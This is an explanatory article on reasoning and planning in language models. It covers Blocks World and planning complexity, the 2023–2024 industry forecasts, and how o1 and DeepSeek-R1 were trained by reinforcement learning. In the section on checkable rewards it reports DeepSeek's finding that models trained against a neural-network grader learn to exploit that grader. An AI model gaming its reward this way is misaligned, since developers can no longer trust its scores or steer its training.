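# Reasoning and planning as the next step for multimodal language models, and how progress was measured

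## What reasoning and planning mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. A multimodal language model also accepts images, and often sound or video. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat services that run on such models. In 2023 and 2024, the heads of the leading AI laboratories forecast that the next main advances would come in reasoning and planning. Researchers have since tracked both abilities with tests that range from picture exams and block-stacking puzzles to unfamiliar games and day-long work tasks. People still disagree about what a high score means, partly because "reasoning" and "planning" are used loosely in everyday speech. Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has an exact definition of planning that also applies to language models.

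### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A full answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

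$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training, called next-token prediction, adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this product rises for the texts in a very large collection. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns a program that continues any text into one that responds to requests.

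The training objective has no term for truth, logic or goals, but a model trained on it may still learn to do logic. A system that can add will find the last line of a worked sum easier to predict, so training favours learning arithmetic where it helps prediction. Training also favours memorising a sum that appears often enough, so the objective alone doesn't show whether a model has learned to add or has memorised the sum.

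Images enter by way of an encoder, a component that converts a picture into a series of number lists, which the model processes alongside the text tokens. OpenAI added image input and spoken conversation to ChatGPT in September 2023, and Google announced Gemini in December. A user of such a system could photograph a chart and ask about the trend, have a handwritten page typed out, or turn a sketch of a web page into code. These models generally started on the answer straight away, unless the user asked for working. (Training models to reason at length came to market in 2024.)

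A model's chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. A model of the usual design does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has only that much to use if it answers at once. If it writes out steps first, they become part of the sequence and later tokens can build on them, much as a person uses scrap paper.

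From here on, reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. If the 340 above had been 350 and the model had still written 408, its answer would not have depended on that step, so the process would not count as reasoning.

### States, actions, a start and a goal

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *Planning and Optimization*, a University of Basel lecture course (Helmert and Röger, 2025), describes the input as an initial state, a set of actions that change the state, and a goal. The output is either a plan or a confirmation that no plan exists. The course covers classical planning, where a single agent knows the whole state and each action has only one possible outcome. These assumptions don't hold for a real journey, where trains can run late and roads can close.

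A state can be written as the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent may take it, and effects, the facts it adds and deletes. Applying action *a* in state *s* removes the facts that *a* deletes, then adds the facts that *a* makes true (Kvarnström, 2018, *Automated Planning*).

$$\gamma(s,a)=(s-\text{effects}^-(a))\cup\text{effects}^+(a)$$

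A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and the goal facts hold at the end. Planning therefore requires reasoning as defined above, because whether the fifth action is allowed depends on the effects of the previous four. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, a standard notation that conventional search programs can read directly.

### Three blocks

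The field's favourite example is Blocks World, in which an agent rearranges blocks on a table. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that it has little practical significance and attribute its popularity since the 1960s to its clarity and simplicity. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, uses a version with four actions. The agent can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, or stack a block on another. The agent has one hand, which must be empty before it can take hold of a block. Only a clear block, one with nothing on top, can be moved or have another block placed on it.

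In one planning problem, block C sits on block A, block B is on the table beside them, and the goal is to stack A on B and B on C.

```
start          goal

                A
C               B
A   B           C
```

The goal has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C", and an obvious approach is to achieve them one at a time. Suppose the agent begins with "A on B". It unstacks C from A, puts C down, picks up A and stacks A on B. To put B on C, the agent must first unstack A from B and put it down. It then picks up B and stacks it on C. A is no longer on B, so the agent needs two more actions to put it back. The Cardiff University lecture notes *Blocks World* list the full sequence of ten actions, four of which cancel out.

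Starting with "B on C" is worse. Putting B on C takes two actions, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower that the agent must take apart to reach it. If the agent keeps treating the two parts separately, it needs fourteen actions in all.

This plan succeeds in six:

| Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
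| Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| Stack A on B | A on B on C |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks must move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it. A and B must each end up on a new support, and C must come off A before A can move. The plan differs in that it interleaves the two parts of the goal. The agent clears A as a step toward "A on B", then completes "B on C" before returning to finish "A on B".

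Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. According to Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Allen Brown proposed it and Gerald Sussman, then a doctoral student at MIT, popularised it. Planners that finish one subgoal before starting the next, which were common in the early 1970s, fail on it. The problem is otherwise easy. Gupta and Nau give a simple procedure that immediately finds the best plan for it by moving a block straight to its final place whenever possible and clearing blocks to the table otherwise.

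### Any plan, or the shortest one

Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up solves any Blocks World problem, and no block moves more than twice. With the three blocks above, this method happens to produce the six-action plan, but it usually makes unnecessary moves. For example, if a tower of ten blocks is correct except that the top block belongs on the table, one move is enough, but this method takes seventeen.

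Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty of finding the shortest plan to what they call deadlocks. In the simplest two-tower case, block A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block is where the other has to go, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. Either will do in this case, but when many deadlocks overlap, the choice affects the length of the plan, and the move that looks best can be wrong. In one of their examples, moving a particular block to the table breaks three deadlocks at once, more than any alternative, yet every plan that includes this move takes at least 16 moves, and a 15-move plan exists without it.

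Finding the shortest plan in Blocks World is provably NP-hard, so no known method is both always right and always fast as the number of blocks grows. Saying that a system "can solve Blocks World" is therefore ambiguous, because a system that has a recipe for valid plans can produce them for any number of blocks and still be poor at finding short ones.

The number of possible states grows very quickly as blocks are added. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, counts 13 arrangements of three blocks, 73 of four, 501 of five and 58,941,091 of ten. Each added block multiplies the count by a larger factor than the one before, and the tenth multiplies it by almost 13. Kvarnström's figures for three, four and five blocks are higher (22, 125 and 866) because they include states in which the hand is holding a block.

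A program that tries every sequence of actions in order of length soon becomes useless as tasks grow. Kvarnström calculates that for a task with 400 blocks, such a search would take about 10<sup>1715</sup> seconds at 10<sup>20</sup> states per second. The recipe handles 400 blocks in at most 800 moves. A huge state space therefore makes blind search hopeless, but the task can still be easy if the planner finds structure that lets it ignore nearly all of the states.

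Most planning tasks have no such recipe. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studied planning in general, using STRIPS, an early formalism that describes actions by their preconditions and effects. It proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and computer scientists generally assume they are harder than NP-complete problems.

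Bylander first showed that limited memory is sufficient. To check whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible state as the midpoint and repeat the check on each half with *N*/2 steps. The halving ends after about log *N* levels, so the program only has to store about that many states at once, even when the plan is extremely long. To complete the proof, Bylander showed how to write the steps of any computation that runs in limited memory as planning actions. A fully general planner could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

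Deciding whether a plan exists within a given length is also PSPACE-complete, so in general finding the shortest plan is about as hard as finding any plan, whereas in Blocks World it is much harder. Restricting planning to simple actions doesn't help much, because Bylander's result holds even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. For actions with one precondition and one effect, the exact complexity was still open when *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) addressed the question.

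These are worst-case results. Under the usual assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast on every task, whether it is used by a person, a search program or a language model. A system could still solve most of the tasks it meets. A model's failure on a huge, tangled instance may therefore be weak evidence of a problem specific to language models, but failure on a task with only three blocks is stronger evidence.

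### Whether the answer is right, and where it came from

Checking a plan is easy even when finding one is hard. A program starts from the initial state, applies the actions one at a time, and stops if a precondition fails. This shows whether the plan is correct, but not how the model produced it. The program would accept the six-action plan above whether it came from a search through the 22 states, the put-everything-on-the-table recipe, or memorized text from one of the many textbooks that print it.

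The difference matters for predicting how the system will do on the next task, though not for someone who only needs this one tower built. A search procedure also works for new goals and new kinds of object. The recipe works for any number of blocks but not for a puzzle where the table is full, and the memorised page works only for this tower.

Pattern matching here means producing an answer because it resembles training examples. This is hard to test directly because it is a claim about hidden machinery, but it has an observable consequence. A model that relies on pattern matching stops succeeding when familiar surface features change and the logic stays the same. The idea is older than language models. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973), a thesis, describes a program that kept a library of procedures indexed by type of problem. The program searched the library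 first and wrote a new procedure only when nothing in it applied. This is sensible, but it goes wrong when the description of a problem matches an entry and the problem itself doesn't.

A close variant of the three-block problem shows how that can happen. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024), a study of written-out reasoning in planning, includes a sample problem with the same starting arrangement, C on A and B on the table, but the goal is B on A on C. The correct plan begins with the same two actions as before, then puts A on C and B on A. A system that answered with the famous plan would be wrong, and the mistake would be informative because the two problems are worded almost identically.

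The opposite change keeps the problem but alters its wording. A renaming test might replace "stack" and "clear" with nonsense syllables and rewrite the rules to match. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) explain that renaming leaves every state, transition between states and shortest plan unchanged, so any change in a model's success must come from the wording.

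If a model's score collapses after renaming, that is strong evidence of pattern matching. A modest drop is harder to interpret, since people also slow down and make mistakes when they have to keep track of nonsense words. A model whose score doesn't drop may have recognised the puzzle from its structure and applied a method from its training data, which is more than matching words but less than working the problem out from scratch.

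A model's chain of thought does not necessarily show how it reached its answer. The model produces the chain by next-token prediction, like everything else it writes, and a correct answer can follow steps that contributed nothing to it. Changing a step and observing the effect on the answer, or examining the model's internal computations, gives better evidence of the process than reading the text.

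### Terms for the tests themselves

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. For example, a Blocks World benchmark that accepts any valid plan measures something different from one that accepts only the shortest.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The Sussman anomaly would make a poor test question because it is probably in that data already. The standard precaution is to write new tasks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 45 new tasks for each kind of puzzle in their study. This prevents a model from relying on memorised answers, but it could still use a memorised method for solving that kind of puzzle.

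A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates one model from another. Saturation reflects the benchmark's range, so a saturated test of small puzzles doesn't show how well the same models would do on large ones.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it inputs, memory and tools during a test. One harness might require a complete plan in a single reply, while another carries out each action and reports the new state, so that the model can recover from a mistake. If the harness lets the model run programs, the model can hand the whole task to a conventional planner, and the score then reflects how well the model describes the problem more than how well it solves it. Corrêa and colleagues allowed no tools when studying this question because they were interested in what the models could do unaided.

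## The forecast of 2023 and 2024 that reasoning and planning would come next

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model, in March 2023. Its early testers already knew it was bad at thinking ahead. Over the next sixteen months, senior people at Google, OpenAI and Meta said they would work on reasoning and planning next, and some named a method or a product.

### What GPT-4 could not do

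Sébastien Bubeck's team at Microsoft Research tested GPT-4 before its release and reported the results in the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The title shows how impressed they were, but Bubeck was blunt about the model's weakness at planning. In a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, he described giving GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asking it to change one digit so that the total changed in a particular way. A person would try a digit, work out the effect and move on to the next. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random. If the choice was wrong, the mistake became part of the text the model was continuing, and the model went on to justify it.

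The computer scientist Cal Newport retells a smaller example from a talk by Bubeck. The model is given 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and has to change one number on the left to make the total 106. The solution is to change the 4 to a 6, which adds two sevens, or 14. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. There are only 36 ways to swap one of the four digits for another, so the size of the search does not explain the failure.

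The team also asked GPT-4 for a poem whose last line was its first line with the words in reverse order. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so it had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". Writing a first line that also reads well backwards requires planning the ending from the start.

*Sparks* was enthusiastic on the whole, but *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) reported that the model could not reliably add or multiply, and called it naive to expect general-purpose language models to plan with any success. It also rejected a popular remedy, which was to have the model pass the hard parts to other programs, because deciding how to split the problem, which program to call and how to combine the results takes reasoning too.

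### What the laboratories said would come

Google was the first to make this forecast, in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced Gemini, a multimodal model still in training. According to Google's (2023) summary of his speech, Gemini was built to enable "future innovations, like memory and planning". A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Wired how this might work. Gemini would combine the strengths of "AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*.

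AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by reinforcement learning, playing many games and adjusting itself toward the moves that led to wins. It chose moves with the help of tree search, which looks at possible moves, the replies to them, and so on.

Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) promised "advances in planning and memory" in future versions, along with a longer context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. They also said that Google's chatbot, Bard, would use Gemini for "more advanced reasoning, planning, understanding and more" starting that day. Google therefore presented better planning as both a current feature and a future one, which makes its forecast hard to prove wrong.

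In a conversation released on 11 January 2024, Bill Gates asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about milestones for the next two years. They had recorded most of the conversation before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In the excerpts in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*, Altman first named speech, images and eventually video, then said that "maybe the most important areas of progress will be around reasoning ability". He said GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways".

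The boldest version of this forecast appeared in April 2024, in the Financial Times article *OpenAI and Meta ready new AI models capable of ‘reasoning’*. It opened by reporting that both companies were on the brink of releasing models that could reason and plan. Meta would start to release Llama 3 within weeks, and OpenAI's next model, which the newspaper expected to be GPT-5, was coming "soon". The executives it quoted were more careful. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, said that her company was "hard at work" on getting models to reason, plan and have memory, but she didn't say that Llama 3 would do so. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that the next GPT would show progress on "hard problems" such as reasoning.

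In July, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale for measuring its progress (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving*, 2024). The levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can help with inventions) and organizations (AI that can do the work of a whole organization). A reasoner can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools, according to the definition quoted in Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024). An agent can act on a user's behalf for several days, according to Quartz. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2.

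Goldman pointed out that this position was convenient for OpenAI, since it suggested that the company was neither lagging behind nor leaping ahead. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) objected that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the vague term that the scale was supposed to break into steps.

### Why they expected it to work

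Altman told Gates that if you ask GPT-4 a question 10,000 times, one of the answers is probably pretty good, but the model can't always identify which one. If he is right, there is reason for optimism, because the model already has much of the ability and is missing a way to select the good answer.

An experiment from May 2023 supports him. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 with a written chain of thought succeeded 4% of the time. When the researchers drew 100 answers per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any of them was right, the figure rose to 49%. Taking the most common of the 100 answers solved only 9%, so a majority vote usually missed the right answer even when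 GPT-4 had produced it.

Yao and colleagues then added a search. GPT-4 proposed several possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and rated the chance of making 24 from the numbers left after each one as sure, maybe or impossible. The surrounding program kept the five most promising positions and repeated the process for the second and third steps. This solved 74% of the puzzles with no change to the model, and keeping only one position at each step still solved 45%. The gain came largely from not committing to a step too early. About 60% of the ordinary chains of thought had already failed after the first step, which can be as little as "4 + 9", the same kind of mistake as the bad opening line of the poem.

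This was a good reason to think that AlphaGo's methods would carry over to language, but the researchers had helped the model a lot by deciding what counted as a step in this particular game and writing the instructions for grading positions. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with steps and grading instructions already defined.

Hassabis explained his reasons in *Demis Hassabis*, a February 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In his account, a large model learns to predict the world, and a planning mechanism on top uses those predictions to search for a way to reach a goal. The better the predictions, the less the system has to search. He said that a traditional chess program such as Deep Blue may look at millions of possible moves for each decision, while AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, looks at tens of thousands and a human grandmaster at a few hundred.

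He also said the main obstacle was defining a reward, the signal reinforcement learning needs to show whether an attempt succeeded. In games the reward can be based on who wins, but it is much harder to define for most things people want done. Hassabis thought a reward could usually be defined for scientific problems.

### The doubters

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed about what was missing, saying in the same Financial Times article that current systems "produce one word after the other really without thinking and planning". He said a system that could reason would search over possible answers, plan a sequence of actions and have a mental model of their effects. His example was an agent that plans and books every step of a journey from an office in Paris to one in New York, including the trip to the airport. Meta was working on such agents.

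LeCun disagreed about where these abilities would come from. In slides for a talk at Harvard that March, LeCun (2024) wrote that language models of the usual kind "can not approach human-level intelligence". He argued that errors build up as a model generates word after word, and that most of what people and animals know is non-verbal. The rules of Blocks World give the effects of every action, but nobody writes down such rules for a kitchen or a motorway, so a planner has to learn them. LeCun thought that text contained too little of the necessary information, and wanted a separate world model, trained to predict what happens in the physical world. Hassabis also thought that language models would not be enough on their own, but he expected them to be part of the final system, and told Patel that they had learned a surprising amount from language alone.

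Newport went further than LeCun. He argued that language models will never plan, no matter how large they get or how intensely developers train them, because information passes through them once, in one direction, so they can't go back and try something else. A reader correctly replied under the essay that this limit applies only to a single token, and added that a model can write out a plan and then follow it. Newport expected progress to come from connecting language models to separate planning programs.

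Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, was more hopeful. In The Conversation's *AI chatbots are bad at planning, but this could soon change* (2024), he used a commute to explain planning. Joining a slow queue for the motorway can let a driver go faster later, but someone who judges each choice separately will never do it. Similarly, a model that adds one word at a time can choose words that leave it no good way to continue. But he thought a change might be close. Google DeepMind had recently published a patent application for a method that looked much like AlphaGo's, and the listed inventors were members of the AlphaGo team. If the work at Meta and OpenAI succeeded, he concluded, chatbots might move from word-by-word generation to planning whole conversations.

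### How the forecast turned out

"Reasoning and planning are next" bundles together several claims, and they did not all turn out the same way.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning will be a main area of progress within two years (Altman, recorded in 2023) | True, with o1 in September 2024 |
| OpenAI is on the cusp of level 2 (July 2024) | True on exam questions two months later |
| Llama 3 will start to appear within weeks (Meta, April 2024) | True, but it was not a reasoning model |
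| The next GPT will come soon and reason better (OpenAI, April 2024) | GPT-5 did reason better, but came in August 2025 |
| Gemini will use AlphaGo's methods (Hassabis, June 2023) | Half true: reinforcement learning without the tree search |
| Later Gemini models will advance in planning and memory (Google, December 2023) | True, though almost any improvement would have counted |

The forecast was most clearly right about reasoning. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and exceeded PhD-level accuracy on a set of physics, biology and chemistry problems. These results come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of a reasoner. A program or an answer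 key can mark all of these questions, and Hassabis had said that a reward would be easiest to find for questions of this kind.

These results provide little evidence about planning in the strict sense. Clearer evidence came in 2026, when Corrêa and colleagues found that the best language models, working without tools, rival dedicated planning programs. Planning therefore did follow, but about two years after spring 2024, when the Financial Times's April report had suggested it would arrive.

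The forecast was weakest on which products would bring reasoning. Llama 3 came out on 18 April 2024, nine days after Meta's London event, and answered straight away like earlier chat models. OpenAI's next big release, GPT-4o in May, improved the handling of images and speech. Reasoning then arrived under a new name, o1. OpenAI followed it with o3 and o4-mini, and *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025) reported their April 2025 release. GPT-5 came out sixteen months after Lightcap had said "soon". In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Altman said GPT-5 was the first model he felt he could ask almost any hard scientific or technical question and "get a pretty good answer". That is roughly the reliability he had told Gates was missing, although he was describing his own product.

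The change at Google was gradual. In May 2024 the company was already advertising a version of Gemini for its search engine as capable of "multi-step reasoning, planning and multimodality", according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Google I/O wrap up note*. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, its first model trained to think at length before answering, came in December 2024, three months after o1-preview. Gemini 2.5 followed in March 2025. The main improvement in memory was longer context. Hassabis told Semafor in January 2025 that research versions could handle more than 10 million tokens, but that models probably also needed something like human episodic memory, which keeps only what is important.

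The forecast's most interesting error was about the method. Hassabis had predicted a combination of reinforcement learning and tree search, and *Tree of Thoughts* had made the search seem like the more important part. The reasoning models that followed rely on reinforcement learning but still write one token after another. A model can write in its chain of thought that an approach has failed and then try another, so it does some searching within the text, without an outside program managing the branches. The closest match to what Hassabis described is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems and isn't a chatbot. In an essay marking ten years since AlphaGo's victory, summarised by daily.dev, Hassabis traces AlphaProof back to AlphaGo's techniques and still lists AlphaGo's search and planning methods among those to combine with Gemini on the way to AGI.

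The executives deserve only moderate credit for foresight, because they were partly describing work their own staff were already doing. Axios notes that by July 2024 Reuters had reported on an OpenAI project called Strawberry, formerly Q*, that aimed at models able to reason, plan ahead and solve problems in several steps. An insider's statement about such a project is good evidence of what the company is trying to do, but weaker evidence of when the work will succeed or which product will include it.

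Of the doubters, Newport did worst, because he had ruled out what happened. Cristianini's conditional forecast held up well. LeCun's claims are harder to judge. In May 2024 he said that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs*. That is very hard to defend after o1 and its successors. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models. He has not changed his mind about language models, and in 2026 he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that they would "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. His narrower point, that a system needs to predict what its actions will do in the physical world, holds up better, because exams in mathematics and programming hardly test it.

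## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: training models to reason at length

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The first well-known one was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI published o1's scores but not its training method. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained, so much of what outsiders know about the method comes from the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

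### Learning from answers that a program can check

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several complete solutions to the same problem. They differ because the software picks tokens at random.
2. A program scores each solution, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't look at the working.
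3. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that the better solutions become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

"Better" means better than the other attempts at the same problem. If *G* solutions receive the scores *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of solution *i* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

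Suppose a model writes four solutions to 17 × 24 and only the first ends in 408. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right one would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a right solution counts for more when right solutions are rare. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

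The software then divides each solution's probability under the adjusted model by its probability under the old one. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the model to maximize the average product. To keep the model from changing too much in response to a few lucky solutions, it stops counting gains once the ratio passes a set limit, and it subtracts a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well a half-written solution will turn out. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't have to train a second model.

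The advantage applies to the whole solution, so one that wrote 350 where it needed 340 and still ended in 408 would earn as much as a sound one. Bad working leads to right answers less often, so over many problems training should favour good steps, but the reward does not require them. (Whether a chain of thought reflects the real process is a separate matter.)

DeepSeek also considered having a neural network grade the reasoning, but found that models trained this way at scale learn to exploit the grader. Hassabis had pointed to this difficulty with rewards.

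### What the training produced

OpenAI compared o1 with its chat model GPT-4o. Apart from the programming contests, these scores allow one attempt per question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| Graduate-level physics questions | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions | 40.2% | 64.7% |
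| Graduate-level biology questions | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge in 57 subjects | 88.0% | 90.8% |

Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME, but the gap is large either way. The gains are largest on questions that take many steps that build on one another and smallest on those that mostly take knowledge, although GPT-4o had little room left to improve on MMLU. In a separate comparison, human raters preferred an early version of o1 for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some writing tasks. o1 also did much better than earlier models on block-stacking problems, and its successor o3 did much better on grid puzzles.

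DeepSeek's cleanest experiment was to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after next-token prediction, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its solutions also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and at one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often when rechecking its work.

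R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek started again with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected solutions and general text. The readable examples did some harm at first, and an intermediate version scored only 59.0% on AIME. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, hardly more than R1-Zero, and did slightly worse on the graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% against 75.8%. But on AlpacaEval, a comparison of chat answers, R1 scored 87.6% against R1-Zero's 24.7%. The later stages mainly made the model usable, since R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability on these maths and science tests.

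### Two ways to spend computation

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute, the computation the trained model uses on a question. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly in both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the computation by the same factor. If going from 10 units to 100 adds ten points, the next ten points require roughly another 900 units.

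The simplest way to use more compute at test time is to write a longer chain of thought. Members of the OpenAI team whose model competed at olympiad mathematics told Scientific American that they had scaled thinking time up to hours, with surprising gains. Another way is to write many chains and choose among the answers. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one chain per question, 83% by taking the most common answer from 64 chains, and 93% by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000.

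The options shown in the two charts differ in cost. A commenter on the online explainer *o1 a technical primer* warns that the charts' axes probably cover very different amounts of computation. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for test-time compute with every question.

The compute used in training and the compute used in answering also affect each other. DeepSeek at first limited R1-Zero's solutions to 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the limit at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. Training also taught R1 to write less on simple problems than on hard ones, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still overthinks some simple problems.

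### Where the search went

A reasoning model answers with a single chain of thought rather than the tree search Hassabis had predicted. The model itself has to detect when an approach has failed, and no mechanism makes it return to an option it skipped.

Much of the search takes place during training. Making sixteen attempts at one problem is a crude search, and the update makes the model more likely to start with the kind of attempt that succeeded.

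R1 needs the checking program only for training. Its standard scores come from the model's text alone, and DeepSeek explicitly contrasts its approach with majority voting and tree search. OpenAI has published less about o1. Some of o1's results relied on verification at test time, including the scoring function that chose among 1,000 answers and the procedure for the 2024 programming olympiad. For the olympiad, a version of o1 wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the system used test cases and a learned scorer to pick 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold. None of this is tree search, but OpenAI hides o1's raw chain of thought and has not described the training algorithm in detail, so outsiders can't rule out that search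 played some part in o1.

### New ability, or better aim?

That olympiad result raises an awkward question. If a model can already produce a gold-medal answer somewhere among 10,000, perhaps training only brings such answers to the front. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on open models with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right. (GPT-4's 49% in the Game of 24 was a score of this kind.)

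With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning beat the base models they had started from. As the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead of its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each, and training raises A to 90% but drops B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

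A model that guesses often enough will eventually hit the right number, so the researchers read the working on the hardest problems the base model had solved. On AIME, five of the six clear cases included at least one sound chain of thought. They also found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could already produce them, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

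The advantage formula offers a partial explanation. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%, and the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. This kind of training therefore mostly improves the model on problems it can already solve sometimes. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, doesn't have this problem. A small model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tried.

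DeepSeek partly agrees. It reports that the base model was trained on a good deal of written reasoning from the web, including many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that this let the model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero's habit of writing "wait" may therefore come partly from that training data.

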